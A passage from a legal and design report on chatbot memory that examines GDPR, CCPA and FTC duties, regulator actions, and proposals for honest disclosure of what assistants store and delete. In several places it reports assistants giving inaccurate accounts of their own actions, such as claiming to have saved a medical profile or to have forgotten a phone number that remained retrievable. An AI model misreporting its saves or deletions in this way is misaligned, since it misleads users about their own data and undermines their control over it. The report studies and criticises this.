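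| The same person connects hospital records to ChatGPT | Only for the hospital's copy | Probably | Yes, for OpenAI's copy |
| Hospital staff use ChatGPT for Healthcare under an agreement | Yes, but the agreement leaves out improved memory | No | No, for information HIPAA protects |

Under the Washington law, a company needs consent to collect health data unless it needs the data to provide something the person requested. It is unclear whether this exception covers details a chatbot saves unprompted. A person who asks for help with an email about epilepsy has requested the email, and the chatbot can write it without saving "User has epilepsy" for later conversations. The company could argue that the person also requested memory by signing up for an assistant that has it. That argument is easier to make for Claude, whose users choose to include sensitive topics, than for an assistant that saves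 health details by default.

The Act excludes people acting in an employment context, so it might not protect someone using a chatbot for their job. People it protects can sue and can require a company to delete their health data, including inferences and archived copies. A company has up to six months to remove the data from its backups.

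## What the law requires

The main privacy laws in Europe and the United States apply to chatbot memory, although they were not written for it, because they cover almost any information a company holds about a person. The EU's GDPR, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and the Federal Trade Commission Act are binding. Regulators also publish guidelines on how they interpret these laws, but courts can reject those interpretations. The EU is now negotiating changes to the GDPR, known as the digital omnibus, which are still proposals.

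### The GDPR, applied to one sentence

Suppose the employee with epilepsy lives in Germany, and the chatbot's background process adds this to the employee's profile: "Has epilepsy, finds early shifts hard, and is thinking of leaving the company." The employee stated the first two details, but the third is a guess based on a request for a cover letter.

All three parts are personal data under the GDPR. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about exam papers, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments. A guess about someone's career plans should therefore count, even if it is wrong.

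| Duty | What the GDPR requires | What this means for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Articles 13 and 14) | Tell people why the company uses their data, on what legal basis and for how long | Explain that a process writes a profile from past chats |
| Access (Article 15) | Give people a copy of their data on request | Supply the whole sentence, including the guess |
| Correction (Article 16) | Correct inaccurate data without undue delay | Remove the guess if it is wrong |
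| Erasure (Article 17) | Delete data on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent | Delete the sentence, and the chats too if the request covers them |
| Minimization (Article 5) | Keep only what a stated purpose needs | Justify keeping the job plans |
| Protection by default (Article 25) | Use only necessary data unless the person chooses otherwise | Justify recording any of this with the settings untouched |
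| Special categories (Article 9) | Meet stricter conditions, usually explicit consent | Get explicit consent before storing the epilepsy |

A company can't easily claim that these duties are technically impossible to meet. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, point out that memory usually sits in ordinary storage that the company can search, much like a customer database. By contrast, the UK's data protection regulator has accepted, in draft guidance quoted by Jarin and colleagues, that correcting or erasing data inside a trained model may require retraining or deleting the model.

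A synthesized memory is harder to correct than a list of entries. Loomba and Leong, writing for a law firm, give the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery that a cake-loving friend would enjoy, which might lead the assistant to conclude that the user is no longer allergic. If the user corrects the profile but the old chat remains, the mistake could return the next time the profile is rewritten. The GDPR requires companies to take every reasonable step to keep data accurate, so a correction that disappears after a week would probably not be enough.

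The law sets no fixed deadline for erasure, but the company must erase the data "without undue delay" and tell the person what it has done within a month, which it can extend by two more in complicated cases. If a chatbot still recalls data two days after a user deletes it, as in the FORGETMENOT audit, the company has therefore not necessarily broken the law. Recall after several months would be much harder to defend if the company had no legal reason to keep the data.

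The minimization rule limits memory less if a company may define its purpose for storing data broadly. If the purpose is "to personalize future conversations", the rule would exclude very little, because almost any fact could be useful one day. If the purpose has to be more specific, such as remembering how someone likes their answers written, the job plans don't belong in the profile. Anthropic's choice to leave health out of Claude's memory by default weakens the argument that a general assistant needs to remember health information.

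The special-category rules also cover information that reveals someone's health indirectly, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2022, so a line about prenatal vitamins could count even without the word "pregnant". Cornelißen (2026), in *Studie*, reports that 35% of the participants in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* had health information in their ChatGPT memory. It is hard to argue that someone who types a diagnosis into a chat to get help with an email has explicitly consented to the chatbot storing it for other conversations.

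### Google's reliance on consent

Google says it relies on the user's consent for Gemini's Memory feature where EU or UK law applies. On the same page, it gives a different legal basis for something very similar. It claims a "legitimate interest" in customizing its services, for example by using past conversations to make Gemini's answers more relevant. This basis doesn't require the user to agree first, but the company has to weigh its interests against the user's, and the user can object.

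Consent under the GDPR requires a clear action, so silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count. UK law defines consent in the same way. Yet Google told British users in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* that the memory setting was "on by default". Google may resolve this conflict by showing users a screen that asks them to agree before the setting takes effect, but the announcement doesn't describe one.

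Li reports in *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* that Google extended past-chat personalization to free users around the world in 2026 but left Europe for later. Li gives no reason for the delay. Legal caution is a plausible explanation, but so are translation and ordinary staged releases.

### Whether a memory summary satisfies the right of access

OpenAI warns that its memory summary may leave things out. The argument that such a summary can't satisfy the right of access has three steps:

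1. On request, a company must supply all the personal data it is processing about the person.
2. An assistant's memory of its user is personal data, including anything it has inferred.
3. The summary omits some of that memory.

If all three are true, the company has to supply more than the summary.

The first step is settled law, apart from some exceptions. In a 2023 case involving an Austrian credit-reporting company, the Court of Justice held that a "copy" means a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data. *Nowak* supports the second step, and so do the access guidelines of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The guidelines list inferred data among the data a company must provide.

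The third step is a question of fact, and OpenAI's own warning is the best evidence for it. The audit also supports it, because the memory pages it tested displayed less than half of what the assistants had stored. Jarin and colleagues based their list of attributes on California's legal definition of personal information, so the missing items were the kind of data that privacy law covers. But they ran their tests before many users had ChatGPT's new summary.

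Article 15 of the GDPR applies when somebody makes a request, so a company doesn't violate it just by having an incomplete settings page. The EDPB allows companies to answer a request partly through online tools, as long as they provide whatever the tools leave out in another way.

A company can argue that it already does this by letting users download their data or write to its privacy team. ChatGPT's download supports that argument only weakly, because it consists mainly of the user's conversations, with some account details, and Zaman and Hoque believe it no longer includes memory entries.

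A company might be able to leave inferences out of a download lawfully. The GDPR's right to data portability, which lets people take their data to another service, covers only data the person "provided", and the regulators' guidelines exclude inferences. So a company could design its export around portability, omit an inference such as "is thinking of leaving the company", and still have to provide it under the separate right of access.

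The transcripts also don't make up for the missing profile, because someone who receives two thousand old chats can't tell from them that the assistant has concluded they are about to resign. If the company stores memories as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that help software find related text, it would need to provide the text they represent for the copy to be intelligible.

Users can still make a formal request, which should produce everything the company holds about them. The company can withhold material that would harm other people's rights, and it can protect trade secrets, but trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold its ranking method than its sentences about the user. British law now limits the duty to what a company can find through a "reasonable and proportionate" search, though this shouldn't do much to excuse leaving out a profile already attached to the user's account.

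The reply is therefore legally correct, but nobody outside the companies seems to have published a study comparing the response to a formal request with what the assistant can recall since ChatGPT's new memory arrived. Even a complete response could be out of date, since it can take a month or more and ChatGPT may have rewritten the profile by then.

### California

The CCPA covers larger businesses that handle Californians' information. It does not generally require them to get consent before collecting that information, but they must give notice of the categories they collect, their purposes, and how long they intend to keep each category. Users can ask for the specific pieces of information a business holds about them, and can have errors corrected. The business has 45 days to respond and can take another 45.

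The law expressly treats inferences as personal information when a company draws them to build a profile of someone's preferences, behavior, attitudes or abilities. Synthesized memory nearly fits that description. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people who request their information are entitled to the inferences a company has generated internally, though the company doesn't have to reveal the algorithm behind them. Courts don't have to follow the opinion.

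California's right to deletion is narrower than its right of access. It covers information the business has collected "from the consumer", so a company could argue that it must delete "Has epilepsy" but not its own guess that the employee wants to leave. The employee could still ask for a correction if the guess is wrong, but if it is right, they have a clearer right to see it than to have it deleted. The GDPR's right to erasure is not limited to information collected from the person.

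An amendment that took effect in January 2025 clarified that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. This makes it harder for a company to argue that a fact its chatbot can output isn't in a form the law covers.

Californians can also limit some uses of sensitive information, including health information, but not uses an average consumer would reasonably expect from the service. Interviews with surprised ChatGPT users in *AI Never Forgets* suggest that many don't expect it to remember as much as it does, though companies could argue that people expect an assistant to remember them. Under regulations in force since January 2026, companies must also assess the risks before they start processing sensitive information. For processing already under way, they have until the end of 2027 to do so.

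Users generally can't sue over these duties, because the CCPA limits private lawsuits to certain data breaches. The attorney general and the state's privacy agency enforce them.

### Deceptive claims and the Alexa case

The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in the United States. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove the company meant to mislead anyone.

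The closest precedent is a 2023 case about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The US government, acting for the FTC, alleged that Amazon had told parents they could delete their children's voice recordings but had kept written transcripts of some recordings after parents asked for them to be deleted. It made a similar allegation about location data. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to stop using deleted voice and location data to improve its products, but denied breaking the law.

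The allegation about transcripts would apply easily to chatbot memory. A company that deletes a chat but keeps a profile sentence based on it has also kept the information in another form. Whether this is deceptive depends on what the company promised. Anthropic tells users that deleting a chat does not delete the memories made from it, so keeping those memories is consistent with what it says. A company that kept them after promising to delete "everything" would be more open to a charge of deception.

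The $25 million penalty was based on a children's privacy law. Under the FTC Act, the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates that order.

Under a law against misleading claims, such as the FTC Act, companies have a reason to word their claims vaguely. Anthropic's statement that everything Claude remembers is listed under Topics is easy to test, and it would be misleading if testers found something missing. (The audit found gaps in an earlier version of the page.) OpenAI's warning that its summary may omit details is almost impossible to disprove, so it gives OpenAI more legal protection but tells users less. The FTC Act also doesn't give people a general right to see what a company has stored about them, so an American who wants the missing details may have no law to rely on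 outside states like California.

FTC staff also warned in a February 2024 blog post that it could be unfair or deceptive for a company to loosen its data practices, such as by using people's data to train AI, and announce this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. OpenAI's November 2026 change to its training promise for health conversations would raise this problem if the company applied it to conversations people had under the old promise. The change would be much easier to defend if OpenAI announced it clearly and applied it only to new conversations.

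### When the chatbot makes the false statement

The rules on deception are easiest to apply to statements that employees wrote and lawyers checked. No employee writes the sentence when a model tells a user "I've saved your medical profile," so the company may argue that it didn't make the claim.

Air Canada made a version of this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of getting a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund.

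Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. It found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The correct policy was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

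The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. The claim was also for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result. The man whose medical profile Gemini claimed to have saved would show reasonable reliance more easily than loss, because he noticed the problem and the coverage doesn't report a financial loss or an injury.

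Courts have ruled both for and against AI companies in later cases, though these concern false statements about other people rather than about a company's own service. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely connected with embezzlement, partly because no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact given OpenAI's warnings about errors and what the journalist using ChatGPT already knew. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg issued an interim injunction against xAI, treating a post by Grok on X as the company's own statement. The post made a false claim about how a German campaign group was funded.

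A false claim about memory is closer to *Moffatt*, since the user is asking a company's product how that product works. The company also controls the records that would show the right answer. Google warns in its privacy notice that Gemini may produce inaccurate information that "doesn't represent Google's views", and this could help Google as OpenAI's warnings helped OpenAI in Georgia. But on the same page Google suggests typing "What do you know about me?" to see the memory summary, so it would be awkward for Google to argue that users shouldn't have believed the answer.

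Injured users in the EU may have another option from December 9, 2026, when member countries must apply new product liability rules that treat software as a product. Someone who had an allergic reaction after an assistant falsely claimed to have saved their allergy could argue that the software was defective, without proving that the company was careless. They would still have to show that the defect caused the reaction, and the company could answer that no reasonable person relies on a chatbot alone to manage an allergy.

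No reported decision seems to deal with a chatbot's false statement about its own memory. *Moffatt* and the Hamburg order suggest that a company would struggle to deny all responsibility for such a statement. Its better defenses would be that it gave a clear warning or that the user lost nothing.

### Regulators in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have been active on chatbots, but mostly on training, advertising and the protection of children.

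In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority announced a €5 million fine against Luka, the company behind Replika. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no working age checks. That September the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how their chatbots act as companions and how the companies use and share personal information from conversations. The orders were part of a study and didn't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

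A Belgian decision from November 2026 is more relevant to memory features. According to the Autorité de protection des données' *L'APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, the regulator received a complaint about an app for making personalized chatbots. It accepted that the company had a legitimate interest in training its model on ordinary conversations, partly because users could reasonably expect this. For conversations that revealed things like health, sexual orientation or religion, the company needed explicit consent and didn't have it. The regulator also found that the company had not been open enough about how it used either kind of data to run and train the chatbots.

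The company has four months to comply, after which it faces penalties of €1,000 a day for each of two violations. It can still appeal. The order concerns training, but the special-category rules apply whether a company puts a diagnosis into a training set or a user profile. An assistant that saves health details by default would need explicit consent or another applicable exception.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads GDPR supervision of many large technology companies, issued its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* on December 4, 2026. Several companies had planned to train models on private emails and messages that their agents could access. The Commission told them this violates the GDPR, and they promised not to do it. It was also concerned about the other people in those conversations, who probably don't know that an agent is reading their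 messages.

The statement covers only training, not whether an assistant may remember the divorce of a user's friend from an email, or whether the friend can find out. The GDPR gives the friend the same right of access as the user, but that right is hard to use if the friend doesn't know the profile exists.

In October 2026 the data protection authority of Lower Saxony in Germany warned about the privacy risks of personalized advertising in chatbots (LfD Niedersachsen, 2026). According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that the company collecting people's data must inform them. OpenAI therefore can't leave this duty to the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations for it.

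No regulator appears to have decided whether an assistant's memory page shows enough, or whether its delete button removes enough.

### The AI Act and the digital omnibus

The EU's AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules in place and adds little on memory. It requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require a chatbot to reveal what it has stored. The EU has postponed some of the Act's deadlines through a separate part of the omnibus, which has been in force since July 2026, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

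The changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its own version on October 21, 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), and the Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The three institutions then have to agree on a final text.

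| Subject | The law now | The Commission's proposal | The Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as personal data | Any information about an identifiable person | A narrower definition | Keep the current definition, with new rules on data that has had names removed |
| Legal basis for AI | Depends on the case | Name legitimate interests as a possible basis | The same, with safeguards and a right to object |
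| Health and other sensitive data in AI | Explicit consent or another exception | A new exception for developing and running AI | The exception, with more safeguards |
| Access requests | Companies can refuse if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive" | More grounds for refusal, including abuse | Simpler handling of unfounded or excessive requests |

The Council's text on legitimate interests covers developing and operating an AI system. If memory counts as operation, a company could more confidently save ordinary details without asking first, and users would have to object afterwards. The exception for sensitive data looks less useful for memory. Cornelißen describes it as covering data that ends up in training material by accident, which the company must delete if it finds it, whereas a detail such as "Has epilepsy" is saved to a profile on purpose.

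Under the Council's text of the new rules, data with names removed would not count as personal for an outside company that can't identify the people in it. But the GDPR would still apply to firms that process data on another company's behalf, so it would still cover chats sent to hired reviewers.

The omnibus could most affect what people can learn about memory by changing their right to access their data. Under the Commission's proposal, a company could refuse an access request or charge for it if the person was abusing their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. Supporters can point to people who file requests only to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the change would weaken a central tool for uncovering unlawful profiling. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities welcomed a clearer definition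 of abuse but wanted it tied to abusive intention, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

The participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* used their right of access to obtain their ChatGPT records and donate them to researchers. Because they were not mainly trying to protect their own data, a company might have been able to refuse their requests under the Commission's wording. A test based on abusive intention would make that refusal much harder to justify, since the participants did not intend to harm OpenAI.

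## Ways to design truthful disclosure

No regulator has spelled out what an honest account of chatbot memory looks like, so companies have to set their own standard. A reasonable one has three requirements:

- Claim nothing false. "I've saved that" needs a completed save behind it.
- Say when the account is incomplete.
- Don't leave the user with a false belief by omitting something.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because a true sentence can mislead. Suppose a user asks whether the assistant has deleted their epilepsy diagnosis, and it replies, "I've removed that from your saved memories." If the assistant can still find the diagnosis in an old chat, the reply is true, but the user will probably think the diagnosis is gone.

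An assistant can meet this standard without listing everything it has stored. Someone asking for a dinner recipe doesn't need that list. Someone who wants to delete something needs a much fuller account than someone who is curious.

### The problem with a partial summary

Let *R* be everything about a user that an assistant can recall, and *D* the part its memory page displays. If the user deletes every item on the page and the deletion affects nothing else, what remains is

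*R* \ *D*

meaning everything in *R* that is not in *D*. The user is left with exactly the details they have never seen. For ChatGPT in the audit by Jarin and colleagues, that would have been 34 of 67.

The case against partial summaries builds on this:

1. The company offers the page as the place to review and delete what the assistant remembers.
2. People who use it that way will take a detail's absence as a sign that there is nothing to delete.
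3. The assistant can still recall some of the absent details.
4. The page therefore gives those people a false belief, even if every line on it is true.

Step 2 is the one a company could dispute, and there is little evidence on it. When Xu and colleagues tested their memory prototype, one participant planned to check the memory list for a protected conversation and treat its absence as evidence that the assistant hadn't memorized it. Another saw the list as a set of inferences, not a full account, and deleted both the entries and the chat to "cover my bases".

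OpenAI's defense is that its help pages disclose the omissions, so a user who has read them has no reason to think the summary is complete. A short overview is also easier to read than sixty separate facts. These are good reasons to offer the summary as an overview.

A warning in a help article does less to justify offering the summary as a way to delete things, because the user has to find the warning first. Only three of the 15 people in the prototype study found the memory controls on their own in the ordinary version, although the researchers had asked them to deal with information they didn't want remembered. Even fewer would probably look for a help article about those controls. The tribunal in the Air Canada case similarly did not accept that having the correct policy on another web page excused the airline.

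Moving the warning onto the memory page would help, but users would still know only that something is missing. The text beside the delete button should also state which kinds of information the page leaves out and whether the button deletes that information. If it doesn't, the company should give users another way to delete it.

### The main designs

| Design | What it gives the user | Main weakness | Testing so far |
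|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at each save | A chance to undo the save at once | A background process may save long after the chat | A related banner, with 15 users |
| Approval before sensitive saves | A decision before the product stores anything | Software has to recognize what is sensitive | Automatic rules, but not approval itself |
| Itemized, editable entries | Text the user can correct directly | Related entries may stay wrong | Edits requested in chat, which mostly failed |
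| Source list | A link from a reply to stored information | It can't show which item changed the reply | Interviews about what users want |
| Answer from a query of the store | A reply based on a search of the records | The search or the model can miss entries | Five research systems |
| Itemized deletion report | A list of what the software removed | Copies it didn't look for | One research system |
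| Outside audit | Evidence that doesn't come from the company | Auditors see only what they can reach | Five consumer products |

### Notices and approval

Zaman and Hoque propose a small notice in the chat, such as "Saved to health context: Hypertension", with buttons to undo or edit the entry. Jarin and colleagues would add why the information was saved, how long the company expects to keep it, and the risks. Neither team tested its proposal.

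A save notice is truthful only if a confirmed save triggers it. For users to conclude that nothing was saved when they see no notice, the product must also never save without one. Anthropic has built this second rule into how Claude handles sensitive topics. If every product applied it to all saves, users wouldn't have to wonder what a product had saved without telling them.

FENCE, a prototype by Xu and colleagues, shows a banner in the chat whenever it keeps a conversation out of memory. A language model running on the researchers' own computer labels each message with any of 15 categories. If a message falls into a category the user has chosen to protect, the conversation goes into "vanishing" mode. It stays out of memory from the start, and the prototype deletes it after 24 hours unless the user chooses otherwise. The banner lists the detected categories and lets the user keep the conversation.

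Twelve of the 15 participants found the memory easier to understand in FENCE than in an ordinary version with only a page for managing entries. The biggest improvement was in understanding why the system had or hadn't saved something. The study compared whole products, so it can't show how much of this was due to the banner. Each session also lasted only about an hour.

Asking users to approve a sensitive memory before it is saved gives them more control than a notice does. Xu and colleagues argue that wrongly saving a detail is worse than wrongly leaving it out, because users can add a missing detail more easily than they can undo an unwanted memory. This is convincing for a breakup or a job search, but less so for a penicillin allergy, because a user who doesn't know the assistant left it out won't add it. A product should therefore also tell users when it has declined to save something.

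Approval remains untested. *HEAMS*, a set of tests for memory systems (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), lists it as something a good system should offer but has no test for it. *HEAMS* did test standing rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information", which a language model applied to each new fact. The rules kept out at least 81 of 96 banned facts but also blocked 164 of 1,056 facts that the user had allowed.

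FENCE makes similar mistakes. On 1,300 test messages, its model found 82% of the category labels the researchers agreed on, and about a third of the labels it applied were wrong. Google's larger Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94%, but about a third of its labels were also wrong. With an approval step, a false alarm means the user is asked an unnecessary question instead of losing a memory. But if the software misses a sensitive detail, the product will save it without asking.

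Even a correct label can lead to the wrong result. One participant pointed out that a novelist might want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past. The participant also called it "not ideal" to exclude a whole conversation from memory because of one message, since some chats contain months of unrelated work.

### Editable entries and source lists

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues for memory that users can inspect, correct and delete. It points out that memory can contain mistaken inferences, and that users are at a disadvantage when an assistant has information they can't see. It also warns that developers could discourage people from using the controls by burying them in a settings menu, and suggests that regulators set rules on how many clicks it takes to reach them.

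When Xu and colleagues asked people to remove something in the ordinary version, seven of the 15 typed a request into the chat and two deleted the conversation. So the chat should include a link to the relevant memory entry, since people already look for help there.

Research systems are bad at changing a memory when a user types a request. Goel and colleagues tested five of them, and none carried out more than 4% of the requested edits. The test was demanding because, in each scenario, the assistant also had to update related facts that depended on the changed one. For example, if a user moved from Boston to Denver, a system that changed the city but still recommended their old gym in Boston would fail.

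Goel and colleagues conclude that users need an interface for correcting entries themselves. A user could then correct the city, but the entry about the gym would stay wrong unless they found it too. The software could help by showing related entries whenever a user edits one.

A source list links a reply back to stored information. One person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues insisted that the assistant "has to know why it used this memory". But the software can record only which memories it placed in the context window, not which of them changed the reply. Designers could therefore truthfully label the list "Information available for this reply", but not "Why you got this reply".

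Such a record is practical to keep. Goel and colleagues' test software logs every memory operation, along with the messages and tool calls the model saw. Anthropic's Claude also links to the past chats it uses as sources and gives users the option to delete specific conversations.

### Asking the store, and deleting from it

An assistant can answer questions about its memory more reliably if it searches the stored records first. To test this, Goel and colleagues gave each system memories about one topic along with unrelated ones, then asked what it had stored about that topic. In 320 scenarios, a language model graded whether the answers were complete, gave the origin of each memory, identified outdated memories, and avoided invented or irrelevant details.

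The researchers also tested 100 requests to delete a fact and 164 to change one:

| System | How it keeps memories | Average score for describing them | Deletions that worked | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | Recent entries, word for word | 84.0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| MilaMem | Entries as written, with a search function | 82.6% | 47% | 3.1% |
| HippoRAG 2 | Original passages, linked by a map of facts | 81.6% | 0% | 3.7% |
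| Mem0 | Short facts written by a model | 80.7% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Letta | Notes edited by an internal agent, plus an archive | 65.9% | 19% | 3.7% |

Answers could earn partial credit, so a score of 84% doesn't mean that 84% of them were complete. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the search had missed something or the model had left it out of the answer. To prevent the model from leaving entries out, a product's software could print the matching entries and their number itself.

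These figures come from one run of each research system and don't show how ChatGPT or Claude would perform. Some of the zeros reflect how the researchers connected the systems to the test. For example, Mem0 can delete a record by its ID, but the test setup didn't use that function.

MilaMem, which Goel and colleagues built themselves, had the best deletion rate. When a user asks it to forget something, it looks for matching memories, hides them from future searches and reports which ones it has hidden. The hidden text remains in a separate log. They state that MilaMem's report covers only the memories it selected, not other mentions of the same information.

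A deletion report can be completely accurate even if the assistant can still produce the fact the user asked it to delete. More than half of the requests to MilaMem failed the test, although some of these failures may involve facts it couldn't recall in the first place. A better report would list what the software removed, what it found but left in place, and where it didn't look.

Such a report could have helped one participant in the study by Xu and colleagues. Using the ordinary version, the participant asked the assistant to forget a phone number, and it confirmed that it had. When the participant tested this by asking for the number, the assistant said it did not remember. But the number was still visible further up in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it." Another participant deleted something twice and complained of getting "no notification" that it was gone.

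### Outside audits

Outside audits matter because all the other designs depend on the company's own software. Testers who work only through the chat can find omissions in a memory page, as Jarin and colleagues did, but they can't confirm that the page is complete. An auditor who could read the stored records of a few test accounts could check the page directly.

Users could do a simpler version of this with their exported data. Anthropic says exports include all memory data, so a Claude user could compare the export with the memory page and Claude's answers. A mismatch would reveal an error, but all three could agree and still be incomplete. Zaman and Hoque reported a gap in ChatGPT's exports, so its users probably can't make this comparison.

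An audit also goes out of date when the product changes. Xu and colleagues suggest that companies publish each version of their rules on what memory may contain, so that auditors can tell which rules applied on a given day. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to make companies disclose all information about a user that can influence later replies, including background profiles as well as memory entries.

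### Attribution Shield

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* proposes a tool that acts before the assistant saves anything. Attribution Shield predicts what ChatGPT might remember from a message and suggests a less revealing way to ask the same thing:

1. The user types a message, and the tool reads it along with the earlier messages in the conversation.
2. A language model predicts the memory that ChatGPT could write.
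3. The tool warns the user if the predicted memory contains sensitive information.
4. It suggests a rewording that keeps the question but removes the link to the person. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

The researchers adapted three openly available models, either by fine-tuning (further training) them on about 87 messages from five users or by putting ten examples in the prompt. Two of the researchers compared predicted memories with real ones and rated 78% as very similar with fine-tuning and 84% with the ten examples. A prediction took less than half a second.

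They then tested the rewordings on about 36 messages that had led to real memories:

| Result | Fine-tuned model | Model given ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judged the rewording less tied to the user | 94.4% | 100% |
| Two researchers judged it more private | 100% | 95.8% |
| The answer stayed as useful | 87% | 91% |

This is promising for so little training, but the only question in the test was which of two messages revealed less about the user. The test didn't check whether ChatGPT would stop saving a memory. The researchers collected the answers through OpenAI's developer interface, and according to Jarin and colleagues, such interfaces don't include the memory feature.

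ChatGPT can also save a memory from an impersonal question. In one of the study's examples, someone asked what Schopenhauer meant by a sentence, and ChatGPT saved that the user was exploring Schopenhauer's concept of the subject. In the same way, it could save that someone is looking for ways to quit cannabis.

Some questions also need personal details. A woman in the study listed her symptoms and a blood sugar result and asked about diabetes. A general question about the signs of diabetes would have hidden her condition, but she wouldn't have learned what her own result meant.

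The tool could also interrupt people with warnings more often than most would tolerate. While preparing the training data, GPT-4o flagged personal details for rewording in at least 12,784 of 22,971 messages, or 56%. These messages came from conversations in which ChatGPT had saved something, so the rate in other chats may be lower.

Attribution Shield has to read everything the user types. If it ran on another company's servers, that company would receive the sensitive details too. Zaman and Hoque suggest a filter on the user's own device, which could replace sensitive words or attach a "Do Not Store" flag to the message. The flag would suit the woman with the blood test better, because the chatbot could still read her results. But it would work only if the chatbot's company honored it, and the idea is untested.

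### Three model answers

The facts in an assistant's answer about its memory should come from the software that manages the memory, as Xu and colleagues also recommend. Even giving the model the right records isn't always enough, as Smyth and colleagues found with their file-reviewing agents.

Goel and colleagues also argue that the memory system should be responsible for a user's information, because that information outlasts any one conversation and several assistants may share it. In practice, the software could fill in the memory entry, the number of matches or the result of a deletion, and the model could write the rest of the sentence.

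When a user asks "Did you save that?", the software needs to check the result of the save and read the new entry back. If it saved the user's penicillin allergy, a good answer is: "Yes. I saved 'Allergic to penicillin'. You can change or delete it in your memory settings." If the save failed, the assistant should say so. If a background process might add the detail later, the assistant should answer: "Not yet. This chat may be added to your memory later, but I can't tell whether the allergy will be included."

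If a chatbot can't check whether it saved a user's allergy, it should say, "I can't confirm that I saved your allergy. I'd suggest checking your memory settings and mentioning the allergy again whenever it matters."

**"What do you know about me?"** To answer this completely, the assistant would have to search every source it can draw on, including saved entries, any background profile, past chats and connected apps. That could take a long time, but an answer that covers only some sources can still be honest if it names the rest: "You have 14 saved entries, listed here in full. I can also look things up in your past chats and your email, but I haven't searched those."

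An assistant that can't access the memory store should say, "I can see a few details in this conversation, but I can't see everything stored about you, so this isn't a complete list."

**"Have you deleted it?"** The software has to confirm that the entry was deleted, then search again for other copies, including entries worded differently. A good answer about the epilepsy diagnosis is: "I deleted the entry 'Has epilepsy'. You also mentioned it in a chat on March 3, which I can still search. Do you want to delete that chat too?" The answer should also mention any copies the company keeps for a limited time.

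If the assistant can't check whether a deletion happened, it should say, "I can't confirm that anything has been deleted. You can delete the entry in your memory settings and the chat from your history." It shouldn't promise to forget, because the user could reasonably take that to mean the information has been deleted.

### The costs of telling users more

People stop reading notices that appear too often. ChatGPT's older memory list would have produced few for most users, but a background process that keeps rewriting a profile could produce many more. A product could notify users immediately about memories involving health, money or other people's secrets, and collect the rest in a weekly list.

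Controls take effort even when people like them. In the study by Xu and colleagues, participants using FENCE no longer had to watch what the assistant remembered, but they had to choose categories and decide on exceptions. The typical rating for mental effort fell from 4 to 3 on a nine-point scale with FENCE, a difference that could be due to chance.

A complete list of memories is useful even if hardly anyone will read all two hundred entries, as long as someone worried about a particular diagnosis can search for it. Expiry dates would also keep the list short. One person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues wanted a "timed deletion function", which would suit memories of a holiday plan or a cold.

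Exposure to other people is harder to solve, because a page that shows users everything the chatbot has stored about them also shows it to anyone holding their phone. A notice that includes a saved detail, such as hypertension, has the same problem. It would be safer to display only "New memory saved" and show the details after a tap.

Jarin and colleagues suggest asking for consent, a password or a PIN before showing the most sensitive memories. This check would have to cover the assistant's answers as well as the memory page, because otherwise a relative who shares the device could type "What do you know about my health?" It would also have to keep those memories out of ordinary replies on a shared device, so the user would lose some of the benefit of having them.

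Synthesized memory is the hardest case. A sentence such as "Finds early shifts hard and is thinking of leaving the company" may draw on ten chats, so a notice for each fact makes little sense, and deleting one chat may not change the sentence.

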